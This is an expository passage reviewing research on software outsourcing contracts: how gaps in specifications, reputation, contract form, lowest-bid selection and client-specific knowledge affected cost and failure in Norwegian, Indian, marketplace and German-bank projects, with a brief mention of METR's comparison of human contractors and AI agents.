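The finished systems are better evidence. The table gives the main results for the Norwegian firms, which Anda and colleagues call A to D. Days are calendar days from project start until the system was in operation.

| Firm | Price | Days | Reliability | Usability score | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | second lowest | over 81 | good | 113 | good |
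| B | second highest | over 81 | good | 86 | poor |
| C | about €8,750 | 79 | poor | 84 | poor |
| D | €56,000 | 65 | fair | 117 | good |

Simula tested all four systems to make sure they had the required functions, so the researchers expected only minor differences in functionality. The systems differed a good deal in other respects, and a higher price did not reliably mean a better system. Firm A charged much less than firm D but delivered a more reliable system, while firm B charged more than A and delivered one that was harder to use and maintain.

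To measure reliability, the researchers counted the defects found in use, doubling a defect's weight with each step in severity. The weighted totals ranged from 10 to 31, a reproducibility of 2.1. Only one defect turned up in more than one system. If a misleading sentence in the specification had caused most of the defects, several firms would probably have made the same mistake. Most of the defects therefore look like the firms' own errors, although there were too few to be sure. In an earlier experiment, however, 27 students wrote the same small program, and their versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

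The study by Anda and colleagues is weak evidence that writing more about usability made the systems more alike. They rate the reproducibility of usability as high, and they suggest that the specification may have contributed by covering usability more clearly than reliability or maintainability. But the four usability scores give a reproducibility of just under 6, which is only medium by the paper's own limits. The scores also have no natural zero. The researchers note that one could add a constant to all of them, and adding 100 to each would double the reproducibility without any change in the programs. The results for single tasks are less uniform too. Firm C's system did very badly on one of the three tasks that users tried and very well on the other two.

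Maintainability is how easily programmers can correct and change a system later. Simula hired two experienced developers to judge it by reading the code, one for 60 hours and the other for 16. They thought firm B's design was too complex for such a small system. Firm D's system was much larger than firm A's, apparently because firm D hoped to make later changes easy. Firm C had paid little attention to design, and the researchers rated its code poor.

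Sjøberg, who uses different letters for the firms, reports that a later experiment reversed this verdict on firm C. Its system was the easiest to maintain because it contained so little code. Even if the client had asked for a "maintainable" system, as the clinic asked for a "friendly" message, it would have had no agreed way to tell which firm had supplied one.

Four of the outsourcing firms in Jørgensen's study also built the program. All four programs met every requirement in the specification, but they differed greatly in robustness and ease of use. An independent expert rated two of them good, one medium and one poor. Of the two firms that charged between $2,000 and $4,000, one built a program rated good and the other built the one rated poor. Across both projects, the eight systems were most reliably alike in their required functions, so a client who checked only those functions would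 have had little reason to prefer one system to another.

### How the firms filled the space

Some of the differences came from how each firm worked. All four Norwegian firms delivered late, and how long they took was unrelated to their agreed schedules. Firm D had the second-longest agreed schedule but finished first. Its developers worked full time in the same room, while those of firms B and C sat in different offices and sometimes worked on other jobs during the project.

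Firm B took its design method from a textbook. Anda and colleagues suspect it did so because it believed Simula expected such a method, although Simula had encouraged the firms to use whatever suited them. If so, the firm misunderstood its client and was not being opportunistic. The complex design that followed probably made extra work for the firm.

Firm A had underestimated the job. The consultant who prepared its estimate had no further part in the project, and halfway through, the project manager told the researchers that he was tempted to cancel to avoid losing more money. The firm finished the system to its usual standard to protect its reputation, although under a fixed price it could have saved money by doing only what the specification required. It overran its schedule by 58%. Simula got a better system than it had paid for, but the researchers think that in a large project Simula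 would probably have had to renegotiate and pay more.

The client also had to do part of the work. Simula's staff clarified requirements, attended design meetings, tested each system and helped install it. This took 155 hours for firm C and between 85 and 108 for each of the others. Anda and colleagues assume that the client's time costs €60 an hour, which puts the hours spent on firm C at €9,300, more than the firm's own price. When they include the client's time for both firms, D costs 3.4 times as much as C instead of 6.4 times.

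These hours include testing and installation as well as questions about requirements, so they measure more than gaps in the specification. Sjøberg attributes the extra hours for firm C to testing, since the firm had done little of its own. He adds that the project might have failed with a less competent client. The cheapest firm in Jørgensen's study likewise needed more support than the others, took about three times as long as planned and delivered the worst program.

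### Why the differences do not measure the gaps

The two projects show that competent firms can meet the same written requirements with systems that differ in design, reliability and ease of use, but not how much of that difference a better document would have removed. Every firm that built a system worked from the full specification, so there was no comparison group with a poorer one. Jorgensen and Grimstad (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, randomly gave 46 outsourcing companies either an original specification or a different version, but paid them only to estimate the work. Researchers can make such comparisons more cheaply with AI agents by removing information from a task and running it again.

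Simula also chose its four Norwegian firms because their prices differed. Four firms picked at random would probably have been more alike in price and perhaps in how they worked. Each firm built the system only once, so the study cannot separate the effects of a firm's habits from luck. If firm C had started again with another team, its second system might have differed from its first as much as from firm D's.

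Both projects were small. Anda and colleagues expect their results to apply to small systems built by reasonably qualified teams in Norway, and regard the findings as hypotheses for further work. They note that outcomes might vary more in a larger project because there is more to decide, or less because the parties have more time to correct differences. Records of ordinary contracts, including Jørgensen's data from an online marketplace, cover far more projects but do not show what another firm would have built from the same document. Outside software, research teams that analyse the same data can also reach different results.

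### Outsiders and insiders

None of the Norwegian bidders had worked with Simula before, so they all lacked client-specific knowledge. Comparing them therefore cannot show how much that knowledge would have helped. Measuring its effect would require giving the same task to people with and without it.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a small comparison of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It used five recent issues, which are short written requests to correct or change something in a program, from one of its internal code repositories. METR recorded how long the repository's regular maintainers took to resolve each issue, then gave the same issues to outside contractors. Maintainers graded the contractors' solutions as they would any proposed change to their code.

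The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One issue took a maintainer five minutes, so at those ratios a contractor would need 25 to 90 minutes. The researchers use another issue, which took a maintainer 20 minutes, to illustrate how much time knowing the code can save. A maintainer may remember which file handles a feature and why a colleague wrote it oddly, while a contractor has to find the file and then decide whether the oddity is a mistake.

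Both groups had the same request, so its wording cannot explain the gap between them. Skill could explain part of it, since the maintainers and the contractors were different people. But if the contractors were simply slower programmers, they should also have been slower on code they knew. The best test would time the same people on a familiar and an unfamiliar repository, which would hold general skill constant. Without that test, knowledge of the code is the more likely explanation for most of a gap this large, but nobody can say exactly how much.

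METR also gave the five issues to AI agents based on three models from 2024: GPT-4o, o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In METR's other tests, agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Their results on the five issues fit that pattern when METR measured each issue by the contractors' time. A job that takes a maintainer five minutes may therefore be as hard for an agent as one that takes an outsider an hour, because neither the agent nor the outsider knows the repository. Five issues are too few to test this properly, and the models are old.

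The contractors could learn much of what they lacked by spending more time with the code, but some client-specific knowledge is not in the code.

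## What records of contracts and projects show

Records of ordinary contracts can show which form of contract the parties chose, who paid for overruns and whether the project failed. They rarely include the specification, so researchers have to look for the effects of gaps in it indirectly, for example in projects with uncertain requirements. Researchers can still use the records to test several predictions from contract theory.

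### Reputation and the cost of overruns

Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote customised software. In their model, as Olken (2008) explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, nobody knows how difficult a project is until the work has started. If the project then overruns, the firm can blame the client for changing its mind, the client can blame the firm for working badly, and the contract protects neither much.

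The client can protect itself by refusing to hire the firm again, or by insisting on a fixed price. But a fixed price leaves the firm with the risk and tempts the client to misbehave, for example by claiming that a new request was always part of the job. Firms therefore prefer time-and-materials contracts, but a client will agree to one only if it trusts the firm not to inflate the hours. The model predicts that firms with better reputations will get more of these contracts.

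Olken uses an earlier model by Tirole to show when the threat of losing a client keeps a firm honest. Suppose the clinic keeps ordering programs from its software firm at $20,000 each. Each costs the firm $16,000 to write properly and, to take an extreme case, nothing to write badly. A firm that cheats makes $20,000 once and then loses the client, while an honest firm makes $4,000 on every program until the relationship ends. If each program has a 10% chance of being the last, an honest firm can expect ten programs and $40,000, which is more than it would make by cheating. At 25%, it can expect only four programs and $16,000, so it does better to cheat. The threat works only if the contractor wants future work, and an AI agent has no obvious equivalent of that motive.

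Banerjee and Duflo could not observe reputation directly, so they used characteristics of each firm that should correlate with it. One is age, because firms that cheat lose clients and tend to close. Others are whether the firm had worked for the client before, whether it belonged to the same company as the client, and whether it was certified as meeting an ISO standard for quality management. Certification may be a weak sign of reputation. Arora and Asundi (1999), in *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development*, found that most Indian software firms regarded it as a marketing ploy, although some later improved their procedures.

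The evidence supported the model. The original contracts and the final division of costs both varied with these signs of reputation, even after Banerjee and Duflo controlled for differences between projects, clients and firms. Young firms were more likely to have fixed-price contracts and paid a larger share of overruns. In the results that Olken reproduces, most of the statistically significant differences in the firm's share were between 15 and 25 percentage points. If the extra work on shared phones cost $3,200, a difference of that size would shift $480 to $800 between the parties.

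The same results show no clear relationship between reputation and the size of overruns. If young firms had paid more only because they were worse at the work, they should also have had larger overruns. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference, but they fit the view that reputation mainly affected who paid. Differences in wealth probably don't explain the choice of contract, because an older firm can usually better afford a loss and should be more willing to accept a fixed price. Bargaining power is harder to exclude, since an established firm with plenty of other work can refuse a fixed price.

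Rathinam (2004), in *Determinants of Inter-Firm Contractual Relations*, used similar signs of reputation to study 48 contracts at Technopark, a business park in Kerala, India. Many were for services such as medical transcription or web design. The parties revised the agreed hours or costs in more than half the cases, on average by about 5% of total expenditure, yet no firm reported a dispute. Rathinam concludes that the firms relied more on certificates and repeated dealings than on the courts. The lack of disputes fits Tirole's prediction that parties who expect to deal with each other again have less to fear from later changes. However, the firms were describing their own behaviour and may have left out quarrels.

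Rathinam also gives a rare measure of how much time it takes to write a contract. In most cases, the proposal, specification and contract together took more than 10% of all the hours spent. On the clinic's 200-hour program, that would be more than 20 hours. Even so, the average contract was only about six pages long.

### What decides the form of contract

According to Bajari and Tadelis's model, clients should choose a fixed price for simple projects and pay the contractor's costs for complex ones. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) examined 93 projects by a leading Indian firm for foreign clients. Of the contracts, 55 were fixed-price and 38 were time-and-materials, according to a published erratum. Uncertainty about the requirements helped explain which form the parties chose, as did team size and a shortage of resources.

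Rathinam's contracts vary in the direction the theory predicts. Highly uncertain and complex projects tended to have time-and-materials contracts, while simple, well-defined work such as web design tended to have a fixed price. However, investments that were useful for only one client had no apparent effect on the form of contract. Such investments are central to the theory of hold-up, but the firms in the sample had made few of them, so this result is only weak evidence against that theory.

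Gopal and colleagues found that contract form also had an important effect on the Indian firm's profit, and that some facts known at signing still affected profit after they controlled for contract form. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, a later study of 93 projects carried out by a leading Indian firm, found that offshore firms earn more on average from time-and-materials contracts.

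Fixed-price contracts were not more profitable, although one might expect them to be if the price fully compensated the firm for the risk of overruns. Gaps in the specification could explain this. Extra work, such as handling the clinic's shared phones, lowers the firm's profit under a fixed price and raises it under hourly pay, so a firm that regularly underestimates such work will earn less from fixed-price contracts. Competition could have the same effect if clients use it to push fixed prices down but trust only a few firms enough to pay them by the hour.

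A fixed price also gives a contractor a reason to cut corners on anything the specification leaves out. But *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality*, a study of 100 projects by a leading Indian firm, found higher quality in fixed-price projects. It attributes this to the firm putting better-trained people on the projects where it had most to lose. Higher quality went with higher profit margins only under a fixed price, where the firm keeps whatever it saves by avoiding mistakes. The study does not show that a fixed price would protect the clinic, because a large exporter can choose whom to assign from a big workforce, while a small firm may have only one programmer.

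### Why raw comparisons of contract forms mislead

Comparisons of contract types have what economists call a selection problem, because clients choose the form of contract partly based on how much trouble they expect. If they pay by the hour whenever the requirements are unclear, hourly contracts will have more overruns and failures even if the form of contract has no effect.

The problem can even make the better type of contract look worse. Suppose clients have 100 projects with clear requirements and 100 with unclear ones, and that time-and-materials contracts lower the risk of failure by a quarter in both groups. Clients use fixed-price contracts for 90 of the clear projects and ten of the unclear ones, and time-and-materials contracts for the rest.

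| Requirements | Risk under a fixed price | Risk under time and materials | Fixed-price projects | Time-and-materials projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8% | 6% | 90 | 10 |
| Unclear | 40% | 30% | 10 | 90 |

About 11 of the 100 fixed-price projects fail, compared with about 28 of the 100 time-and-materials projects. Someone who saw only these totals would advise clients to avoid time-and-materials contracts, even though every client in the example would do better with one.

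Rathinam found that reputable firms tend to get the more complicated and uncertain projects, so a simple count of overruns could make them look less competent than their rivals.

Researchers usually deal with this by comparing projects that are alike in other respects. In the example, comparing clear projects with clear ones and unclear with unclear would give the right answer. But researchers can match projects only on recorded facts. The clinic's practice manager may insist on a fixed price because the firm's salesman was vague on the telephone, and no database will include that. If she was right to worry, the fixed price will appear to have caused the problems she expected.

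*On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* uses a more elaborate method, a switching regression, which estimates how the parties choose the form of contract and, separately, how profit arises under each form. A researcher can then estimate what a fixed-price project would have earned under time and materials, after correcting for unrecorded reasons behind the choice. A firm needs this comparison because a higher average profit from time and materials does not mean that every project would have earned more that way. The correction depends on assumptions about the unrecorded reasons, and it is most convincing when something affected the choice of contract and affected profit only through that choice. With 93 projects, small errors in the assumptions can change the estimates a good deal.

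In a study of a single firm, differences between contractors cannot explain the results, but differences between clients still could. A pattern at one large Indian exporter also may not hold elsewhere.

### What predicted failure on an online marketplace

Jørgensen's *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* analysed 785,325 projects from May 2001 to October 2012 on vWorker, a website where clients posted software jobs and contractors bid for them. The jobs were small, with an average price of $146. Nearly all had a fixed price, so the data cannot show how the form of contract affects the outcome. In 90% of the projects, the client and contractor were in different countries. They typically never met and communicated only over the internet, so the contractor had little chance to learn what the client had left out.

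Jørgensen counted a project as a failure if it started but never finished, or if the client rated the contractor's work at 3 or less out of 10. By that definition, 14% of projects failed, and about four-fifths of the failures were cancellations. He then estimated how facts known at the start of a project were related to its odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success). The table gives the main results, each with the other facts in his model held constant.

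| Fact known at the start | Compared with | Odds of failure multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Client and contractor had worked together before | They had not | 0.17 |
| Under 5% of the contractor's earlier projects had failed | 5% or more | 0.51 |
| Under 9% of the client's earlier projects had failed | 9% or more | 0.51 |
| Contractor had no earlier client ratings | High average rating | 2.26 |
| Contractor had taken no skill test | Good pass rate | 1.67 |
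| Price was ten times as high | The lower price | 1.91 |
| Client and contractor were in distant regions | Same region | 0.99 |

A project with a 20% risk of failure has odds of failure of one to four. Multiplying those odds by 0.17 reduces the risk to about 4%, so earlier work together made a large difference. Reputation and client-specific knowledge could each explain this. A contractor who has worked for the clinic before wants to keep the clinic's business, and may also know about the letter D.

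But clients rarely rehire a contractor who did badly, so a repeat contract also suggests that the last project went well. Jørgensen regards an earlier project as the best available test of a contractor's skill. The 0.17 figure therefore combines the effects of the contractor's knowledge of the client and the client's knowledge of the contractor. Separating them would require comparing equally good contractors who did and did not know the client, which the marketplace records do not allow.

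The client's record predicted failure about as well as the contractor's. Jørgensen cautiously interprets this as evidence that the client's skill matters almost as much as the contractor's. Poor specifications could explain the result, but so could clients who cancel projects on a whim or answer questions slowly. Distance between the parties made no clear difference, which surprised him because many managers believe that offshore work is riskier. However, clients who use such a marketplace may differ from companies that send large projects abroad.

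Larger projects failed more often, as one would expect if their specifications had more gaps. But larger projects also give the contractor more chances to make ordinary mistakes, and the records don't measure how complete each specification was.

Jørgensen tested whether the model could predict failure by building it on projects from 2001 to 2008 and applying it to 347,667 later ones. It correctly identified 75% of the failures and 67% of the successes. Of the roughly 133,000 projects it predicted would fail, 26% failed, compared with about 5% of the rest. A client who abandoned a project because of a warning would therefore usually have been wrong, but a warning might be a good reason to ask for an early draft or to choose another contractor.

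Jørgensen's results stayed almost the same when he kept only one randomly chosen project for each client and contractor, and they were similar from year to year. The measure of failure is less reliable. On a related set of larger projects, 72% received the highest possible rating, and clients' comments suggest that some who gave scores of 8 or 9 were seriously dissatisfied. Some dissatisfied clients apparently gave no rating.

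Clients are especially likely to miss gaps that take time to cause harm when they rate a project. If the clinic had bought its program on vWorker, it could have tried a few messages, found that they arrived and given the programmer a 10. The confidential reminder might not have reached the father's phone until a month later. Jørgensen acknowledges that better testing by clients would have turned some of the recorded successes into failures.

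### Choosing the lowest bid

In *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, Jørgensen argues that a fixed price often fails to protect software clients from a contractor who has underestimated the work, because the specification leaves parts of the product open. A contractor who is losing money can save effort on those parts, such as how easy the program is to use.

The lowest bidder is also more likely than the others to have underestimated the work, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose several firms' estimates for the clinic's program average 200 hours, that this average is right, and that one firm estimates 100 hours. That firm may be unusually efficient, or it may have overlooked something. Jørgensen calculates how much of its apparent advantage is real by multiplying the correlation between estimated and actual hours by the spread of the actual hours divided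 by the spread of the estimates. In his example the correlation is 0.6 and the estimates vary twice as much as the actual hours, which gives 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Only 30 of the 100 hours the firm seems to save are then real, and it should expect to need 170 hours. The clinic has hired a contractor who will probably work 70 hours more than planned without extra pay.

To test the argument, Jørgensen analyzed the 111,487 vWorker projects that cost at least $100 and attracted more than one bid. Of these, 28% failed, twice the rate for the whole marketplace. Very few clients had worked with their contractor before. Among contractors with equally good records, choosing a bid 25% below the average raised the odds of failure by 9%, which would increase a 28% risk by about two percentage points.

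The larger effect came from clients who focused on price and neglected skill. The contractors they chose had failed in 14% of their earlier projects, compared with 11% for the clients who cared least about price. Jørgensen found that projects failed 30% of the time when the contractor had a record typical of the first group, and 22% when the record was typical of the second. Across all the bids, he found no correlation between price and the contractor's record, so a client could often have found a cheap contractor with a good record.

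Incompetent clients might both choose cheap contractors and manage their projects badly, so the low price itself might not cause the failures. Jørgensen tested this by adding each client's earlier failure rate to the analysis. That rate helped to predict failure, but the estimated effect of a low price hardly changed. Other differences between clients could still matter, such as how carefully they wrote their specifications.

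*Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* reports that choosing a low bid raised the odds of failure more for expensive projects than for cheap ones. For projects under $100, the odds of failure were 5% lower when the client paid at least the average bid than when the client chose a bid at least 20% below it. For projects above $1,000, they were 35% lower. A larger project probably gives a struggling contractor more places to save effort, which would fit the argument about gaps in specifications. But the records do not show where contractors saved effort, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

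### How two companies rewrote their contracts

In *Learning to Contract* (2004), Kyle Mayer and Nicholas Argyres studied a series of contracts between a personal computer manufacturer and one of its software engineering suppliers. Such a series can show how a client and contractor learn from their mistakes, which marketplace records of thousands of pairs of strangers do not. The contracts changed considerably over the years, and changes in what the companies stood to lose could not fully explain why. Mayer and Argyres attribute much of the change to the two companies learning how to work together and how to write contracts with each other.

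The companies learned slowly, and they tended to add terms in response to problems they had met rather than use one problem to think of others. In the clinic's case, a second contract would probably include a term on shared phones, but might still have none on patients who reply to a message. This fits Tirole's idea that thinking of a term takes more effort than writing it, since the parties don't have to imagine a problem they have already met.

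The case fits less well with his prediction that parties who expect to deal with each other again will write less complete contracts. Trust may reduce the need for a term, but experience makes it easier to write, and experience seems to have had the stronger effect here. The study covers one relationship that lasted, and companies that failed to learn may have stopped dealing with each other before anyone could study them.

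### Changes to engines and roads

Keith Crocker and Kenneth Reynolds (1993) tested the trade-off between drafting costs and later trouble on US Air Force purchases of jet engines. *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* measures completeness by the pricing terms, with a firm fixed price as the most complete. The Air Force accepted less complete contracts when the technology was less settled or the work was further in the future, which agrees with Bajari and Tadelis. It wanted more complete contracts from a manufacturer with a history of disputes, which resembles the Indian evidence that clients protect themselves more against contractors they do not trust. The Air Force's choices moved in the direction the theory predicts, but this does not show that it chose the best possible contracts.

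Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated what changes to California highway contracts cost beyond the extra work itself. Contractors who expect a road design to need changes also expect interruptions and arguments over payment, and they raise their bids to cover them. By comparing bids with the changes later made, the researchers put these costs at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, much more than the contractors gained from weak competition or from knowing their own costs better than their rivals did. The estimate supports Bajari and Tadelis's emphasis on the cost of renegotiation, which the ownership models leave out. The same share of the clinic's $20,000 contract would be $1,500 to $2,800, but road contracts list measured quantities of asphalt and earth, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for software.

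## Inside offshored projects

Contract records seldom show what people did when a specification turned out to be inadequate, so researchers have to talk to the people involved. Many have studied offshored projects, in which the client sends work to another country, usually because wages there are lower. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, compared six projects that a large German bank gave to Indian contractors. They wanted to know why the bank benefited much more from some than from others, when lower wages should have helped all six.

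The researchers held 27 interviews, mostly about two hours long, with the bank's project managers, team members and business staff, and with people who worked for the contractors. Two of the bank's senior managers helped choose the projects, which had to include some that seemed economically successful and some that did not. Six projects chosen this way can show how costs arise, but not what share of offshored projects have them. They also did not compare the projects with similar work done inside the bank or by German contractors, so they cannot say how much of the cost came from using a contractor abroad.

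### Four costs on top of the price

Dibbern and colleagues define extra costs as all the time, effort and resources the client spends beyond what it pays the contractor. They looked at four kinds that arise after the contract is signed. Specification and design costs come from the client's own staff defining what the program must do or working out how to build it. Knowledge transfer means teaching the contractor about the client's business and systems. Control means checking that the contractor is doing the right work, and coordination means fitting the two sides' people and tasks together.

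These costs can cancel out a lower price. Suppose an offshore firm offers to write the clinic's reminder program for $12,000 instead of $20,000. If the practice manager's time is worth $50 an hour, 160 extra hours of explaining and checking would use up the $8,000 saving.

Teaching and specifying can partly replace each other. The practice manager can explain how the receptionists keep their records, so that the programmer can work out what to do about a surname with a stray D. Or she can tell him to skip those records, which he can do without knowing why. Dibbern and colleagues expected such instructions to work badly when the client's knowledge is tacit.

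The table gives their ratings for the six projects, starting with those that needed the most client-specific knowledge.

| Project | Client-specific knowledge needed | Specification, design and knowledge transfer costs | Control and coordination costs | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New current-account system | High | High | Low to medium | High |
| Billing system for corporate customers | High | Medium | High | High |
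| Maintenance of a payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| Maintenance of a subsidiary's payment software | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| Maintenance of customer-access systems | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| New web portal | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, because the bank had not recorded how many hours its staff spent helping the contractors. Managers on two projects said nobody had gone back to check the original cost calculations. Business staff on the web portal sometimes worked more than 14 hours a day, and no calculation included that time.

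A few interviewees did give figures. The manager of the billing project needed three more people to coordinate the contractor's staff in Germany, which easily added €600,000. On the account system, the bank had expected the contractor to do 60% of the work. According to a member of the business staff, the contractor did about 30% and the bank did the rest.

To check their ratings, the researchers counted how often the bank's interviewees mentioned an extra cost. The two projects with the highest ratings had the most mentions, 6.5 per person, and the project with the lowest rating had the fewest, 3 per person. The match was weaker for the projects in between, where the web portal had more mentions per person than the payment platform despite having a lower rating.

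### When the specification was not enough

The account system shows why client-specific knowledge was so expensive to pass on. The bank wanted to merge two systems, which its programmers had built up over almost 30 years, into a new one. Only a few people still understood the old systems. The documentation was enormous but had gaps, and the old programs applied business rules that even the business department no longer knew, so the department could not have put them into a specification, however carefully it wrote one.

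The bank expected the contractor's staff to learn the business rules by analysing the old programs with the contractor's software tools. They did not learn enough about the business this way and continued to depend on the bank's employees. Those employees explained the old systems, wrote more of the specification than planned and took over part of the design. Some flew to India to help with the testing.

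On the payment platform, the bank tried to deal with the problem by writing more down. Four outside consultants wrote detailed specifications while the contractor's staff were in Germany to learn the system. This left the bank's employees with little extra specification work, though the consultants' time was also a cost. The employees still spent a great deal of time explaining. The project manager estimated that 60% of the necessary knowledge was on paper and the rest in people's heads, and complained that his German colleagues had to keep repeating the same explanations.

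In the billing project, the contractor had to write the functional specification, which describes what the system must do. When the bank's staff inspected it, they found many gaps. One team member said the contractor's staff had not questioned anything the bank gave them. The bank then took back the lead on everything except programming, allocated the work itself and checked the quality. A client who leaves the specification to the contractor therefore still needs enough knowledge and time to notice what is missing.

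### Opportunism or ignorance

Dibbern and colleagues give two explanations for why clients spend more on control and coordination when a project requires a lot of client-specific knowledge. One comes from Williamson's theory. A contractor who learns how the bank calculates its charges cannot sell that knowledge to another client, so he is tempted to put too little effort into learning it, or to move trained staff to other clients' projects without telling the bank. The bank supervises him to prevent this.

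The rival explanation is that the bank would have to supervise even an honest contractor. The contractor's staff may work hard and still deliver the wrong thing because they do not know how the bank works, so the bank has to check the results for mistakes. This view also predicts higher costs for teaching the staff and specifying the work, which the theory of opportunism does little to explain.

Both explanations predict more control and coordination, so the ratings in the table do not show which is right. The account system does not fit that prediction well, because it needed the most client-specific knowledge but had only low to medium control and coordination costs. The researchers suggest that the bank could choose between strategies. It put most of its effort into teaching and specifying on the account system and relied more on supervision for the billing system.

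The test therefore depends on why people said they spent the time. The bank's staff mostly described the contractors' staff as highly motivated and willing to learn, even on the account and billing systems. The software still fell short because its programmers did not understand the requirements or the business logic behind them. Bank employees spent more time than planned looking for errors, but rarely said this was because they feared being cheated. Dibbern and colleagues conclude that most of the extra costs were not caused by opportunism.

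The one practice they found that might count as opportunism was how the contractors staffed the projects. Many team members came straight from university, and in four of the projects people kept leaving. On the billing system, one key person learned a great deal from the bank and then left for good, so the bank had to explain everything again to someone else. The manager of the payment platform read the CVs of almost every proposed team member and tried to persuade good people to stay.

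Some of this turnover was deliberate. The contractor for the subsidiary's payment software brought in experienced people from special centres to start a project and train a local team, then moved those people elsewhere. The researchers call it opportunism when a contractor plans such a move and does not tell the client before signing. They also apply the term to programmers who leave for a better job, but this stretches it, because a programmer may never have promised the bank anything.

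The account system is the best evidence that a contractor's lack of knowledge can be expensive on its own, even without high staff turnover. The project had some of the highest extra costs, although its contractor reported annual turnover of 7% to 8%, compared with an Indian average of about 30%. A bank employee who always dealt with the same people said they had learned and the quality had improved.

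However, interviews reveal ignorance better than opportunism. A programmer who does not understand a rule will show it when he tries to explain it, but one who is secretly saving effort has good reason to act confused. The contractors' staff were also more guarded in the interviews than the bank's, and the bank's supervision may have prevented some of the opportunism that the researchers looked for and did not find. The six cases therefore make it hard to argue that clients supervise only because they fear being cheated, but they do not show that contractors are generally honest.

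This is close to Hendry's theoretical result about honest agents. A contract term requiring the contractor to keep certain people on the project might have reduced turnover, but no penalty would have revealed the business rules hidden in a 30-year-old program.

### How much earlier experience helped

Dibbern and colleagues use the term "absorptive capacity" for a contractor's ability to take in and use outside knowledge, which depends largely on what it already knows. When a contractor's absorptive capacity was low, the bank spent more on all four activities. Experience with the same client helped most when it was relevant to the new job.

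The customer-access project had the lowest extra costs and was the only one without quality problems. Two members of the contractor's team already knew things that the bank would otherwise have had to teach them. The project leader had worked on another project for the bank and knew how the bank's systems depended on each other. The other had moved over from a related project and knew how the systems exchanged data.

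The contractor on the account system had also worked for the bank before, but on very different projects. Its staff knew the client but not the old programs they had to replace. Jørgensen's marketplace records could not show whether repeat projects did better because of what the contractor had learned about the client. The two bank projects suggest that such knowledge does help, but only if it covers the part of the client's business that the project involves.

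Experienced staff may not fully explain the low cost of the customer-access project. The work also needed less client-specific knowledge, since most of it consisted of standard technical upgrades and the bank could document most of the processes involved. It was also the only one of the six projects with a time-and-materials contract. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of experienced staff, easier work and a different contract.

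### Why people did not ask

In several of the projects, the bank discovered misunderstandings late because nobody on the contractor's side had raised them. A team working on the subsidiary's payment software spent a long time on a document that went in a completely different direction from what the bank wanted. The bank then asked to see partial results earlier. On the web portal, the programmers asked few questions, and those they asked showed that they had not understood how the pages should work, so the business department drew a storyboard.

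The manager of the account system noticed that nobody would tell him when they had not understood. He began asking the contractor's staff to explain back what they had just heard, and only then learned how much they had understood. In the clinic, the practice manager could similarly ask the programmer to describe what the program will do on a Friday before a Monday appointment. This might reveal a misreading that the programmer would never have asked about.

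The bank's staff attributed the silence mainly to Indian culture, saying that their Indian colleagues respected hierarchy, tended to say yes and carried out instructions without questioning them. A contractor's representative on the billing project insisted that culture was never a problem. All six projects paired a German client with Indian contractors, so the study had no other pairing for comparison, and Dibbern and colleagues warn that their own German background may have biased them. Inexperience could also explain much of the silence. A graduate in a first job may not know which questions are worth asking and may not want to look incompetent in front of a customer.

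In *Innovating or Doing as Told?* (2008), Natalia Levina and Emmanuelle Vaast point to differences in status. They studied a large financial services firm that had sent difficult software work to several countries, particularly India and Russia. The people at home had more resources than those abroad, and the higher status this gave them got in the way of close collaboration. A programmer with low status risks more by telling a client that a request makes no sense, so he may do as he is told even if he has noticed the problem. One bank employee said that by the end of the billing project's interviews, the contractor's staff had begun to raise problems themselves, which suggests that the habit can change as trust grows.

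The firm in Levina and Vaast's study used both outside contractors and wholly owned subsidiaries. Differences between countries created barriers to collaboration, but whether the firm owned the offshore centre mattered much less, largely because it treated both kinds of centre alike. In the economic theory of ownership, buying the contractor would give the client the residual control rights, but that alone would not make a junior programmer more willing to question a specification. The study covers only one firm, and ownership could matter more at a firm that treats its own employees very differently from outsiders.

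Asking questions is only one way to reach a shared understanding. Paul Vlaar, Paul van Fenema and Vinay Tiwari studied a project at one of India's largest offshore contractors, with some staff on site and others in India, for MIS Quarterly's *Special Issue on Information Systems Offshoring* (2008). They distinguish between offering others an interpretation (sensegiving), seeking one from them (sensedemanding) and challenging one they already hold (sensebreaking). People did these things when they differed in knowledge or experience, or when the requirements were complex, unstable, ambiguous or new.

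Suppose the clinic's programmer notices that he doesn't know what the D in front of a surname means, and a receptionist explains it. If a colleague then asks whether the patient is really the person who reads the text message, the colleague is challenging an assumption the programmer and receptionist shared, and they may discover the problem of shared phones. Vlaar and colleagues found that challenges of this kind were especially useful for developing new understandings, as opposed to passing on what somebody already knew. A contractor who only asks about unclear wording would miss the problem, because the clinic's sentence about sending each patient a message seems clear.

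### People who carry knowledge between the two sides

The bank's projects often depended on a few people who knew both sides. On the account system, the manager hired two German consultants who had worked with the bank before, and found them very important for explaining the business and writing specifications. Most of the contractors also kept a few staff in Germany, who could settle complicated points in person instead of through several rounds of calls and emails. One employee on the account system thought even neighbouring offices were too far apart and both sides should share a room.

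Jørgensen found no clear effect of distance on failure in his marketplace data. The bank's experience need not contradict this, because most marketplace jobs were small and probably required less knowledge of the client. In the German cases, distance caused the most trouble on the account and billing systems, where the bank's employees had to travel to India to help. Dibbern and colleagues call their evidence for this pattern slight, and they could not test it properly with only one pair of countries.

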